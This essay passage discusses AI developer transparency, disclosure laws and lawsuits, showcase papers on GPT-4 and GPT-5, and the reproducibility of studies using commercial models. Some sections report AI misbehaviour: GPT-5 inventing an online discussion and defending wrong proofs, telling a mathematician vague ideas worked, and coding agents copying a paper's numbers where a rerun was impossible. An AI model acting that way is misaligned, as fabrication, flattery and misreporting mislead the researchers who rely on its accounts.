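Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that participation also fell, from 74% of the companies it contacted agreeing to write reports in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Reports that the researchers had to write themselves scored about half as much on average as those written by companies, partly because a company can reveal unpublished information in its own report, and partly because companies that decline may be more secretive anyway.

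Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but a year later it gave no figure for its new model. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power in 2024 and didn't name a provider in 2025. Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues link such changes to the field's shift from research to commerce.

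Companies disclose least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points in that category. They earned 25% for information about how people use their models and 26% for compute, compared with 69% for their rules on acceptable use. What companies disclose on several of the indicators directly affects whether outsiders can repeat or interpret a result.

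| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of its own capability tests | 12 |
| Detailed architecture | 5 |
| Amount of training data | 5 |
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning its capability tests | 2 |
| Code for training and running the model | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Twelve companies published scores, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts used to produce them. The standard is strict, since a company that describes its prompts but doesn't release its code gets no credit. Even so, the low number is hard to explain by trade secrets alone.

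### Reasons for secrecy

Falcon thought OpenAI was mostly trying to stop rivals from copying it. He said that earlier OpenAI papers had given enough detail for companies such as Anthropic to reproduce many of the results, and that competitors were copying each new product faster than the last. His account supports both sides of the argument, since openness had let other teams confirm OpenAI's findings but had also reduced its lead.

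Google told the index researchers that it would not disclose its training compute because competitors could combine that figure with the number of weights, the architecture and a summary of the data to work out its approach. This is plausible because training a standard language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so anyone who knows the compute and the number of weights can estimate the amount of data.

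IBM disclosed all of this for Granite and estimated the model's total cost at $10 million. But IBM sells a fairly small model to businesses that want assurances about its training data, so it has more to gain from openness than Google does, and probably less to lose. Companies seem to hide their training methods because of rivalry, but that is a poor reason to hide the prompts and scoring code used to produce a benchmark result.

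The argument from misuse applies most clearly to weights, which people could run without the company's safeguards. Models have become much more capable since 2023, so Sutskever was partly right to predict that safety would matter more. A description of a model is less dangerous than the model, and knowing how many chips a company used would hardly help someone plan an attack. There are exceptions. Google warns that details of its data sources could help attackers plant harmful text in them. However, 8 of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, described how they protect their weights from theft, even though one might expect them to be especially cautious about that. Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher at a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's safety reasons were good but that individual companies should not make these decisions alone.

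Companies are less keen to mention copyright as a reason for withholding training data. Schmidt found it hard to believe that competition and safety were OpenAI's only motives, because hiding the data also makes it harder for writers and artists to sue. Vincent asked Sutskever about this, and he replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of weights. He did not answer when asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material. That does not prove that OpenAI was hiding anything, but the incentive to do so is strong. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Wan and colleagues list such litigation among the causes of secrecy about data, but a company's fear of being sued gives the public no reason to want the data kept secret.

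Disclosure also takes work. One company told the index researchers that its team was too busy to write a report. Some information, such as a model's environmental impact, is hard to measure, and Google points out that the industry has no standard method. The work involved is a weaker excuse for not releasing test materials, because the company has already written the prompts and code to run the test.

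### Disclosure laws

The European Union's AI Act requires developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training data. The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025, and the penalties took effect a year later. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble calls for a summary that is broad rather than technically detailed and that takes trade secrets into account. It suggests, for instance, that developers list their main data collections and describe the other sources in words.

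OpenAI (2026) last updated its summary for GPT-5.2 on 30 July, three days before penalties began. OpenAI writes that the summary's information on types and quantities of data applies to GPT-5.2 "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". Because one description covers all these releases, researchers cannot use it to tell whether OpenAI changed the data between any two of them.

The Act also requires more detailed technical documentation, but developers provide it to regulators on request and do not have to publish it. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act only encourages companies to consider making such documents public. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, observed in 2026 that developers' commitments increasingly favour private over public disclosure. OpenAI gave an early example in the GPT-4 report, where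 it promised to share further technical details with selected third parties. Regulators and invited testers may learn a lot this way, but other researchers still cannot check the results.

California's AB 2013 is more specific. Since 1 January 2026, it has required companies that offer generative AI to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the 12 topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, when the company collected them, and whether it used synthetic data. Companies can give the number of data points as a range. The law exempts certain security, aviation and defence systems but has no exemption for trade secrets.

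Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued to block the law three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law takes its property by making secrets public, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. It says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

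California replies that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law and criticized xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force during the appeal.

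xAI could still turn out to be right about the Constitution. One of the appeal judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, which is a fair question about a law with such open-ended topics. But the summaries that companies have actually posted make the trade-secret complaint hard to credit. OpenAI's groups the data for all its systems into sources such as public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data. xAI's uses similarly broad groups. A competitor would learn almost nothing from either that it could not have guessed. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law "modest on its face", and so far it has been modest in practice too.

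Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad First Amendment ruling for xAI on appeal could threaten other disclosure laws, including California's SB 53, although supporters of these laws think xAI will probably lose. SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety policies, along with summaries of their risk assessments for each new model. Unlike AB 2013, it lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and must keep the full version for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing but have to trust the developer's reason for removing it.

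None of these laws requires a company to publish the prompts and settings behind its benchmark scores, so a researcher who read every required disclosure still could not repeat an announced score. A high-level summary of training data could help a little with contamination. If a company discloses that it trained on public code repositories, readers have some reason to doubt its score on programming problems taken from such repositories, though they still cannot tell whether a particular problem was in the data. Researchers supporting AB 2013 rightly list benchmark contamination among the things that undisclosed data can conceal (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026), but a high-level summary can conceal it too.

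The summaries would be even less useful to someone trying to replicate a model from scratch, who would need the data itself or instructions detailed enough to reconstruct it. The law could do more for people who just want to rerun a test, by requiring any developer that advertises a benchmark score to publish the prompts and code that produced it. Outsiders would still need access to the same version of the model.

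## Striking demonstrations reported by researchers with early access

Some of the most discussed claims about any language model concern a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI never released. In September 2022, about six months before GPT-4 came out, a small group at Microsoft got access to an early version. They signed non-disclosure agreements and couldn't discuss the model with anyone else, so some of them met every Friday to compare what they had seen, according to interviews in This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*. In March 2023 they published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a long paper arguing that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do anything the human brain can.

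### Eggs, a unicorn and a rhyming proof

Sébastien Bubeck, the paper's lead author, wanted tasks whose answers GPT-4 could not have read online. He asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. An older version of ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and putting the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in a three-by-three square, and then adding the laptop, the bottle and the nail, in that order.

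Bubeck wondered whether a model trained on text could draw, so he asked GPT-4 for a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams in mathematical papers. GPT-4 wrote code that produced a crude but recognizable unicorn, with an oval body, rectangular legs and a yellow triangle for a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that it had memorized a unicorn, so the researchers deleted the lines that drew the horn and turned the animal to face the other way. When they gave the edited code to a new session of GPT-4 and asked it to add a horn, it put the horn on the head.

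The horn test is better evidence than the original drawing because a model that was only copying a memorized unicorn would have had trouble placing a horn on an altered one. The researchers changed a condition and checked whether the model could still do the task, much as Pfungst did with Clever Hans.

The rhyming proof is less persuasive. Bubeck and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to prove in verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The usual proof multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adds 1. Dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so the list must be missing a prime. This argument is in many textbooks, and GPT-4 had almost certainly seen it in training, so only the verse was new.

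Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, gave GPT-4 a puzzle about what people believe. In the puzzle, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-4 correctly answered that John would still expect to find the cat in the basket. It added that the box and the basket think nothing, since they are not sentient. Lee said the answer gave him joy and made him lose sleep. But psychologists have used puzzles of this type for decades, so GPT-4's training data probably included many similar ones.

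The anecdotes about the unicorn and the eggs got most of the attention, but the paper also reported some success rates, including on sums such as 116 × 114 + 178 × 157. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to write out each step, it got every answer right with numbers up to 40 and 90% right with numbers up to 200.

### A version that outsiders could not use

OpenAI had not yet trained the early GPT-4 to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted content. Nathan Labenz, who also tested an early version, recalls in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg* that it would do almost anything a user asked, and even answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. OpenAI therefore had good reason not to release this version.

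Microsoft said that the public GPT-4 was less powerful than the version its researchers had tested, according to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times. If an outsider asked the public model to draw a unicorn and got a shapeless blob, the cause could be bad luck, the later safety training, or a flattering choice of examples in the researchers' paper. Outsiders could not tell which, so a failure to repeat the result was only weak evidence against the paper.

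Outsiders also had to rely on the researchers' judgement about which tasks were new. In the Microsoft Research podcast interview *AI Frontiers* (2023), Bubeck said he was sure that nobody had posted a TikZ unicorn online, because nobody would draw one in a mathematical language. He also said that he and his colleagues did not know exactly what data OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. The horn test made memorization less likely, but his claim that the task was new was still partly a guess.

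### Critics and the case for informal tests

The researchers admitted in their introduction that their subjective and informal approach might not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University cited this admission when he told the New York Times that big companies were "co-opting the research paper format into PR pitches". On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the linguist Emily Bender called the paper a "fan fiction novella". Bubeck and Lee said they had settled on the word "sparks" partly because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

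Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Wired that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims" (Siebel School, *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage*, 2023). Ringer also worried that praising a system's intelligence encourages people to trust it when it is badly flawed. Ringer's criticism seems fairer than Bender's, because GPT-4 did put the horn on the unicorn's head, and a reader can find that interesting without accepting that GPT-4 was an early AGI.

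Bubeck defended his method by arguing that GPT-4 might have been trained on every standard benchmark. He gave the example of BIG-bench, whose creators had hidden a code in the files to help detect this problem. GPT-4 could reproduce the code, which is consistent with OpenAI's disclosure about BIG-bench. Bubeck added that the older benchmarks were too easy for GPT-4, and that tests for people rest on assumptions that fail for machines. A job interview, for example, assumes that candidates will remember today's work tomorrow, which GPT-4 would not. He also said that creative tasks have no single right answer, so a film review that differs from the one in the benchmark may be worse or better.

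These are good reasons to invent new questions, but they don't explain why the researchers didn't count the results. Bubeck's group could have written 100 stacking puzzles with different objects, put each one to GPT-4 once, and had every reply marked by people who didn't know which model wrote it. The questions would have been just as new, and readers would have learned how often GPT-4 got them right. Kamar herself told the New York Times that the model's behaviours were "not always consistent", so the lack of counts matters more.

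### How much a displayed success reveals

Readers can learn little about how often a model succeeds from a published success alone, but they learn much more if the researcher also reports the number of attempts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time. The chance that it fails 30 independent attempts in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a researcher who tries 30 times has about a 96% chance of getting at least one success. The table compares this model with one that succeeds 90% of the time.

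| What the researcher can truthfully report | Chance with a 10% model | Chance with a 90% model |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success in 30 attempts | 96% | Almost 100% |
| A success on the only attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Three successes in the only three attempts | 0.1% | 73% |

The better model is nine times as likely as the other to succeed on a single attempt, and 729 times as likely to succeed on three out of three. So a few attempts can be strong evidence if the researcher reports all of them. Bubeck says the unicorn appeared the first time he asked for one, which is much stronger evidence than the best of 30 attempts would be.

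But selection can also happen across people and tasks. If 30 researchers each try a different task once with the model that succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of them has a first-attempt success to report is again 96%. Bubeck's group experimented for months, and the unicorn became famous because it was one of their most striking results.

### The GPT-5 science cases

Bubeck later moved to OpenAI, where he helped put together another collection of striking results, *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). It describes about a dozen attempts to use GPT-5 in research, mostly in mathematics and physics. Half of the 14 authors worked at OpenAI. Unlike the early version of GPT-4, GPT-5 was already on sale. Many of the cases include the exact prompt, the time the model spent reasoning and a link to the full conversation.

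The first case illustrates what they disclosed. Gradient descent is a method for finding the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. A recent paper dealt with how large the steps can be if no step is to bring more improvement than the one before. The answer depends on L, a limit on how quickly the function's slope can change. The first version of the paper proved that any step size up to 1/L works, and the second raised this to 1.75/L, the best possible value. Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the result. It produced a proof for 1.5/L in about 17 minutes.

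If Dₖ is the improvement from step k, η is the step size and Δₖ is the change in slope between two steps, GPT-5's proof arrives at

Dₖ − Dₖ₊₁ ≥ (1.5/L − η)‖Δₖ‖².

The right-hand side cannot be negative when η is at most 1.5/L, so the improvements never grow. Bubeck checked the proof and read the model's reasoning record to make sure it had not found the second version online. He said this was the first paper he had tried, and estimated that some experts could have done the same in hours. He added that OpenAI's internal models had reached 1.75/L without access to the paper, but outsiders could not repeat that result.

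Other cases show how much a knowledgeable user contributed. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI and Vanderbilt University, asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation about rotating black holes. After five minutes it wrongly answered that there were none beyond trivial ones. He opened a new session and asked about the same equation in empty, flat space, which GPT-5 solved. He then repeated the original question and got the right answer in 18 minutes. Lupsasca tried again because he had already worked out the symmetries himself and knew the first answer was wrong, but a user without that knowledge might have believed it.

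GPT-5 supplied a key idea for solving an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in response to a prompt based on comments three people had left on a website. Its attempt to carry out the idea had numerous errors, and human mathematicians finished the proof. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge and the Collège de France, wrote that GPT-5 had saved him time but had not yet made a decisive contribution to his work. When he gave it vague ideas, it tended to reply that they worked and to write out details that turned out to be wrong when examined closely.

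The biology case is weaker evidence. Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist, asked GPT-5 Pro whether briefly treating immune cells with a sugar-like chemical would make them better at killing cancer cells. The model predicted that it would, as his unpublished experiment had already shown. But a guess about the direction of an effect has a fair chance of being right. GPT-5 also suggested a follow-up experiment and correctly predicted its result, though Unutmaz warned that it might have gotten the result from a preprint his group had posted.

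Bubeck and colleagues also included an embarrassing case. Two computer scientists had wondered for years about a problem in coding theory, the study of how to protect data from errors. GPT-5 first defended a wrong answer with several faulty arguments and invented an online discussion in which one of them had asked the question. When challenged, it produced an elegant and correct proof of part of the answer. The two completed the solution themselves and were excited until they learned that another mathematician had published the answer nearly three years earlier, using the same proof GPT-5 had given them. Specialists can be wrong about whether a proof in their own field is new, which is a reason to treat Bubeck's certainty about unicorns in 2023 with some caution too.

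Two of the new results come with a rough count of failures. Bubeck, Mark Sellke and Steven Yin built software around GPT-5 for mathematical research and tried it on a few Erdős problems without success. They then tried a conjecture about how often small shapes occur inside trees, which are networks without loops. The system proved it after producing some incorrect proofs, which the researchers rejected. GPT-5 also solved the main part of a problem from a 2012 conference on learning theory, the first they had tried from that source. Readers learn far more from this record than they would from the successes alone. Outsiders can check both proofs, but they cannot rerun the experiment because the paper gives few details about the software.

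These disclosures go well beyond what the public learned about the unicorn, and they were easy for OpenAI to make. But they don't include a success rate for GPT-5 in science. The introduction doesn't report how many other scientists tried the model and got nothing useful, and it warns that results can depend on small details of the prompts and be hard to reproduce.

### From a case to a test

A single surprising success can help researchers decide what to test next. Sellke and the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney gave GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of an Erdős problem that a website listed as open, and the model found a published solution on the first query. They then ran the same kind of search on every problem the site listed as open (685 at the end of October 2025). GPT-5 found existing solutions to 10 and noteworthy partial progress on 10 more. Other mathematicians, including Terence Tao, soon began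 posting publicly on the site the searches that found nothing.

Many abilities that first appeared in reports like these later became routine. In 2023 Bubeck was amazed that GPT-4 could read a description of a made-up software tool and then use it. Companies now sell agents that use tools for hundreds of steps, and testers score them on fixed sets of tasks. Sceptics at the time underestimated how far the technology would go. In *Cargo Cult AI*, an essay on claims that GPT-4 was an early AGI, Levine argued that neural networks can predict accurately only in situations like those in their training, and would probably never think scientifically without new kinds of algorithms. The long reasoning that newer models do before answering may count as a new kind of algorithm, but these models are still neural networks, and they now prove theorems nobody had proved before.

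In 2023, Bubeck told Microsoft Research that GPT-4 could not prove theorems that humans didn't know how to prove, and that a system able to do so would leave "no ambiguity". His 2025 paper reported four new mathematical results, with proofs that readers could check.

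## Repeating published results with the same commercial model or with an open one

Most papers about language models report success rates, and to check a success rate directly, another team has to run the experiment again. If the model is a commercial product, the team can do this only while the company keeps the model online. The team can also look for the same result in a model that researchers can download and keep.

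### Rerunning five studies of GPT models

Angermeir and colleagues tried to rerun recent software-engineering studies. They collected 85 papers from 2024 that experimented with language models. Of these, 78 came from the International Conference on Software Engineering. The other seven came from a conference on automated software engineering, and the team picked them because they carried ACM badges for their code and data. OpenAI's models were used in 69 of the 85 papers. Only 18 of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and the team could run just five.

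They repeated each of the five studies up to 30 times, or until the bill reached about $500, and used the spread of their own results to judge the original. The Bayesian bootstrap gives the runs random weights 10,000 times, and averaging across these reweightings produces a range that covers the middle 95% of results. If the published number fell inside the range, the team counted it as likely reproducible. They did not ask the original authors for help because they wanted an independent test.

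The largest gap was in a study of translating programs between programming languages. The study reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly. In 15 reruns, at about $30 each, the 95% range was 45.6% to 55.3%, and the best run reached 56%. For Go programs, the published figure was 85.5% and the 95% range in the reruns was 50.1% to 54.5%.

Random variation between runs can't explain a gap that wide. The original paper did not state which version of GPT-4 it used, so the team chose the one dated June 2023. They also had to rebuild the software that runs the translated programs. Either difference could be responsible, and so could a mistake in the original study or in the rerun. Also testing the March 2023 version might have narrowed down the cause. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of withdrawn models, that version stayed online until March 2026, though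 only for customers who already used it.

A small change in how a model formats its answers can prevent a published result from being repeated. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) compared two dated versions of GPT-3.5 on writing tests that trigger known software bugs. The March version reproduced 164 bugs and the June version only 72. The researchers read the output and found that the June version was writing whole test files instead of single test methods, which their software could not process. A second team that saw only the lower number could easily have concluded that the model had become worse at reproducing bugs.

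The table gives one result from each of the five studies that Angermeir and colleagues reran.

| Task and measure | Published value | 95% range in reruns | Verdict on the whole study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs, % correct | 79.9 | 45.6 to 55.3 | Not reproduced |
| Summarizing Python code, similarity to a human summary | 16.4 | 14.5 to 15.5 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns, % right on the first try | 11.8 | 7.5 to 9.2 | Not reproduced |
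| Finding security flaws, % of warnings that were correct | 75.2 | 53.1 to 81.5 | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing Mac computer logs, score out of 1 | 0.881 | 0.896 to 0.902 | Partly reproduced |

None of the five was fully reproduced, but some of the failures matter much more than others. The code-summary study proposed adding extra information about the code to the prompt. In the reruns, this still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries worse for Python and PHP, so a team following the paper's advice could have ended up with worse results. In the study of search patterns, only 5 of 26 published values fell within the range, but the main trends held, such as better results when the model had more attempts. In the log-parsing study, 7 of 32 values fell outside the range, mostly by tiny amounts and often because the reruns did slightly better than the original.

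The 95% range is also an odd test, because unstable results pass it more easily than stable ones. In the study of security flaws, the share of correct warnings ranged from 50% to 82% over 30 runs of the same prompt, so almost any published number in between would have passed. The Mac log score, which was more stable, failed by only 0.015.

### Missing code and withdrawn models

Secrecy explains surprisingly few of the cases in which Angermeir and colleagues could not run a paper's study at all. Of the 85 papers, 35 supplied no code or data and another 15 supplied too little. Eight identified the model only as "ChatGPT" or an LLM, and only 29 gave the temperature. Among the 18 papers that had looked complete, six lacked scripts or other files, six had problems with the versions of other required software, and five had bugs in their code. Five depended on models that OpenAI had since withdrawn,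 which was the only cause specific to commercial models. Even among papers with an ACM badge for reusable materials, half did not meet the badge's requirements a year later.

Researchers could have prevented most of these failures without OpenAI's cooperation, since a missing script blocks a rerun whether the weights are public or secret. Angermeir and colleagues did not rerun a comparison group of studies on open models, so they cannot say how much better such studies would have done. They also could not test OpenAI's promise that a dated version stays the same, because too few papers had named one.

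Their own reruns can no longer be repeated. They used the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and OpenAI shut both down on 23 October 2026, according to endoflife.date's list of retirement dates, *OpenAI API models*.

### The end of Codex

In March 2023, researchers learned how suddenly a company could withdraw a model. Codex was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to write code and had offered free since 2021. (OpenAI has since reused the name for a coding agent.) On Monday 20 March, the company told users that it would switch Codex off on Thursday. The thread *Who is still using Codex?* on OpenAI's forum preserves the email, in which the company conceded that the move might be "temporarily inconvenient" and recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo.

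AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer science preprints with "Codex" in the abstract. This count is rough because some of those papers may only have mentioned the model, and it left out papers that used Codex without saying so in the abstract, as well as papers published elsewhere. One user, jkronand (2023), had been preparing a tutorial that combined a year of prompting techniques for school mathematics problems. He said all the papers in that field got their results from Codex's largest model, code-davinci-002. He thought another OpenAI model was probably a close replacement, but comparing two prompts requires using the same model for both.

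OpenAI changed its mind about shutting down Codex within about a day. "We didn't realize how much people liked this model," Sam Altman wrote, promising to keep it available to researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). Logan Kilpatrick, a spokesman, said Codex had always been a free, limited beta, not one of the company's widely available models. That is a reasonable business defence, but less comforting to a researcher halfway through an experiment. AI Snake Oil complained that the researcher programme was opaque, because applicants filled in a form and OpenAI decided who counted as a researcher and for how long.

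Codex lasted longer than its critics had feared. OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) shows that the model was still running in June, and OpenAI later set its shutdown for 4 January 2024. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who had already installed it through the company's cloud service could keep it until 14 June 2024.

By then, the Codex shutdown had already disrupted some studies. *Multilingual Code Co-Evolution Using Large Language Models* (2023) reports Codex results for only one of its two ways of dividing the data, because the shutdown came before the researchers had finished. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) describes how the researchers learned of the shutdown in the middle of an experiment with students. Experiments on people take months to organize, and the researchers wrote that losing Codex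 within the week would have seriously compromised their results. They advise against using proprietary models in such work, though they admit that open ones may perform worse and need expensive hardware.

OpenAI now gives more notice before withdrawing a model. It promises at least six months for its main models and three for specialized versions, though it may withdraw preview models with about two weeks' notice. Six months is enough for a business to switch models, but a paper can easily take that long to get from submission to publication. The API version of GPT-5 Pro, the model used in many of the science cases that Bubeck and his colleagues published in November 2025, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026.

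Model shutdowns now affect thousands of papers. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli et al., 2026) used an open-weight model to extract the names of the models used in 74,029 papers from the main archive of language-processing research. A manual check of 100 papers found the extraction about 95% accurate. Closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic appeared in 20,575 papers. By June 2026, 34% of these papers had used at least one closed model that was already shut down, and for 1,348 papers, every closed model they used had been shut down. The numbers must have risen since, because four months later OpenAI shut down GPT-4, the most commonly used closed model, which was named in 6,513 papers.

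A paper can still be useful after a model it used is withdrawn. Dong and colleagues did not record what each model was for, so they count a paper whose main finding is about GPT-4 the same as one that used GPT-4 to label a few examples. They also overstate the earlier evidence when they write that none of 85 studies relying on OpenAI models could be fully reproduced. Only 69 of the 85 used OpenAI's models, and only five were rerun.

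### What researchers can do, and what it costs

The easiest remedy is better reporting. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact dated version. They propose a checklist that asks authors for the version, how they accessed the model (some go through resellers), its retirement date if the company has announced one, and roughly what the experiment cost. Authors would also have to plan for the model's retirement by either publishing its raw outputs, naming an open-weight substitute and reporting how well it did, or stating that nobody will be able to repeat the experiment exactly. Behavioural scientists have agreed on their own reporting checklist, which the University of Lausanne's *Paper Published* describes.

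Publishing raw outputs is especially worthwhile because it takes almost no effort and lets readers rescore the answers. Rescoring would have exposed the formatting problem in the GPT-3.5 bug study at once. However, readers can't use saved outputs to learn how the model would have answered a reworded question.

AI agents may soon do much of the tedious repair work that Angermeir's team could not complete, though they can't rerun an experiment on a model that has been shut down. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Code got 93.3% of reproduction tasks right for papers published before its training data ended and 96.2% for later ones, so memorized results probably don't explain its success. OpenAI's agent got about 63% right. But when the agents could read the paper, they tended to copy its numbers even where missing code or data made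 a rerun impossible. Claude Code's accuracy on such tasks fell from 100% to 63.3%. A journal that wants agents to check its papers should therefore withhold the published results from them.

Open models deal with that problem directly. *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility* (McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues, 2026), a comment for psychologists, calls on researchers to prioritize open models and standardize their reporting. Angermeir and colleagues suggest running an open model alongside the closed one, which about half of the 85 papers they studied had not done. *The benefits of open-source AI* (Blankvoort, 2026) goes further and argues from the Codex episode that researchers should use strictly open models wherever possible and give commercial ones a limited role.

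Running an extra model adds work and often requires hardware. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, needs 140 gigabytes of memory, more than most single AI chips have. Many academics use smaller models instead. In Dong and colleagues' data, models with 7 or 8 billion weights made up 44% of the mentions of open-weight models whose size was known. Richer countries also used open-weight models more. Countries where the open-weight share was 10 percentage points higher tended to have 20% to 33% higher income per person, although this is only a correlation.

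Testing a large closed model's result on a small open model is a weak check. If both show the same effect, the finding probably isn't a quirk of one company's product, and other teams can keep testing it on the open model after the closed one is withdrawn. If only the closed model shows the effect, the small model may not have been capable enough, and the original result remains unconfirmed. Researchers studying how a popular chatbot treats its users still have to test that chatbot, so a rule allowing only open models would be a poor fit for some questions.

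Hosted models can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so requiring identical output would fail many honest studies even while the model is still online. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026) proposes comparing distributions instead. For example, a political scientist who has a model label speeches as populist or not would repeat the whole task many times and report the average score and its spread. A second team would do the same, and the replication would succeed if the two distributions matched. Angermeir and colleagues had a distribution for the reruns but usually only one published number to compare it with, and that number might have come from an unusually good run.

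This test is fairer but expensive. Thirty runs of the program-translation study would have cost about $900, so the team stopped at 15. They note that another study's experiment cost up to $600 per run, or up to $18,000 for 30. The test also favors unstable results unless readers consider how widely the runs vary, as the study of security flaws showed.

Two matching distributions can also both be wrong. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera show with three datasets that the choice of model can flip the sign of a statistical relationship, so the same factor can appear to make speeches more populist with one model's labels and less populist with another's. An existing method corrects estimates using a sample labelled by experts. Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 speeches as populist. If it overcounts by 6 percentage points in a random 500 that experts also labelled, the corrected figure is 24%. Because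 the correction relies on only 500 speeches, it makes the estimate less precise. Combining several open-weight models recovers much of the lost precision.

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also complain, fairly, that language models are held to a stricter standard than human coders, who disagree with one another and may label the same speech differently a year later. An earlier study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling found that language models' labels varied more over several months than those of paid online workers, except for the labels from an open-weight Llama model run on the researchers' own computer, which varied less. This suggests that the instability comes more from using a model run by someone else than from language models in general.

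### DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1

Sometimes another company rebuilds the result from scratch. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, and published charts in which scores on a mathematics competition rose with more training and more time per answer. It did not put numbers on the charts' computing axis, describe the training method in detail or let users see the full reasoning.

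DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, with public weights and a paper on how it trained the model. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper that September, which was unusual for a leading language model.

DeepSeek's most informative experiment was a preliminary model called R1-Zero. The company took a language model that had been through only its main training run and gave it problems with checkable answers, without any worked examples of reasoning. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers. Software gave each a reward r, mainly for whether the final answer was right or the program passed its tests, and then compared it with the rest of the group:

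Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / standard deviation of r.

If 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive values more likely and the others less likely. Over many rounds, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began going back over its own steps. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added example answers and further training, partly because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read.

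| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces programming contests, share of human competitors beaten | 96.3% | 96.6% |

DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching o1's API from China, so the table compares scores that each company reported for its own model. The 0.6-point lead on AIME amounts to less than a fifth of one problem. Still, the two models were clearly close in performance.

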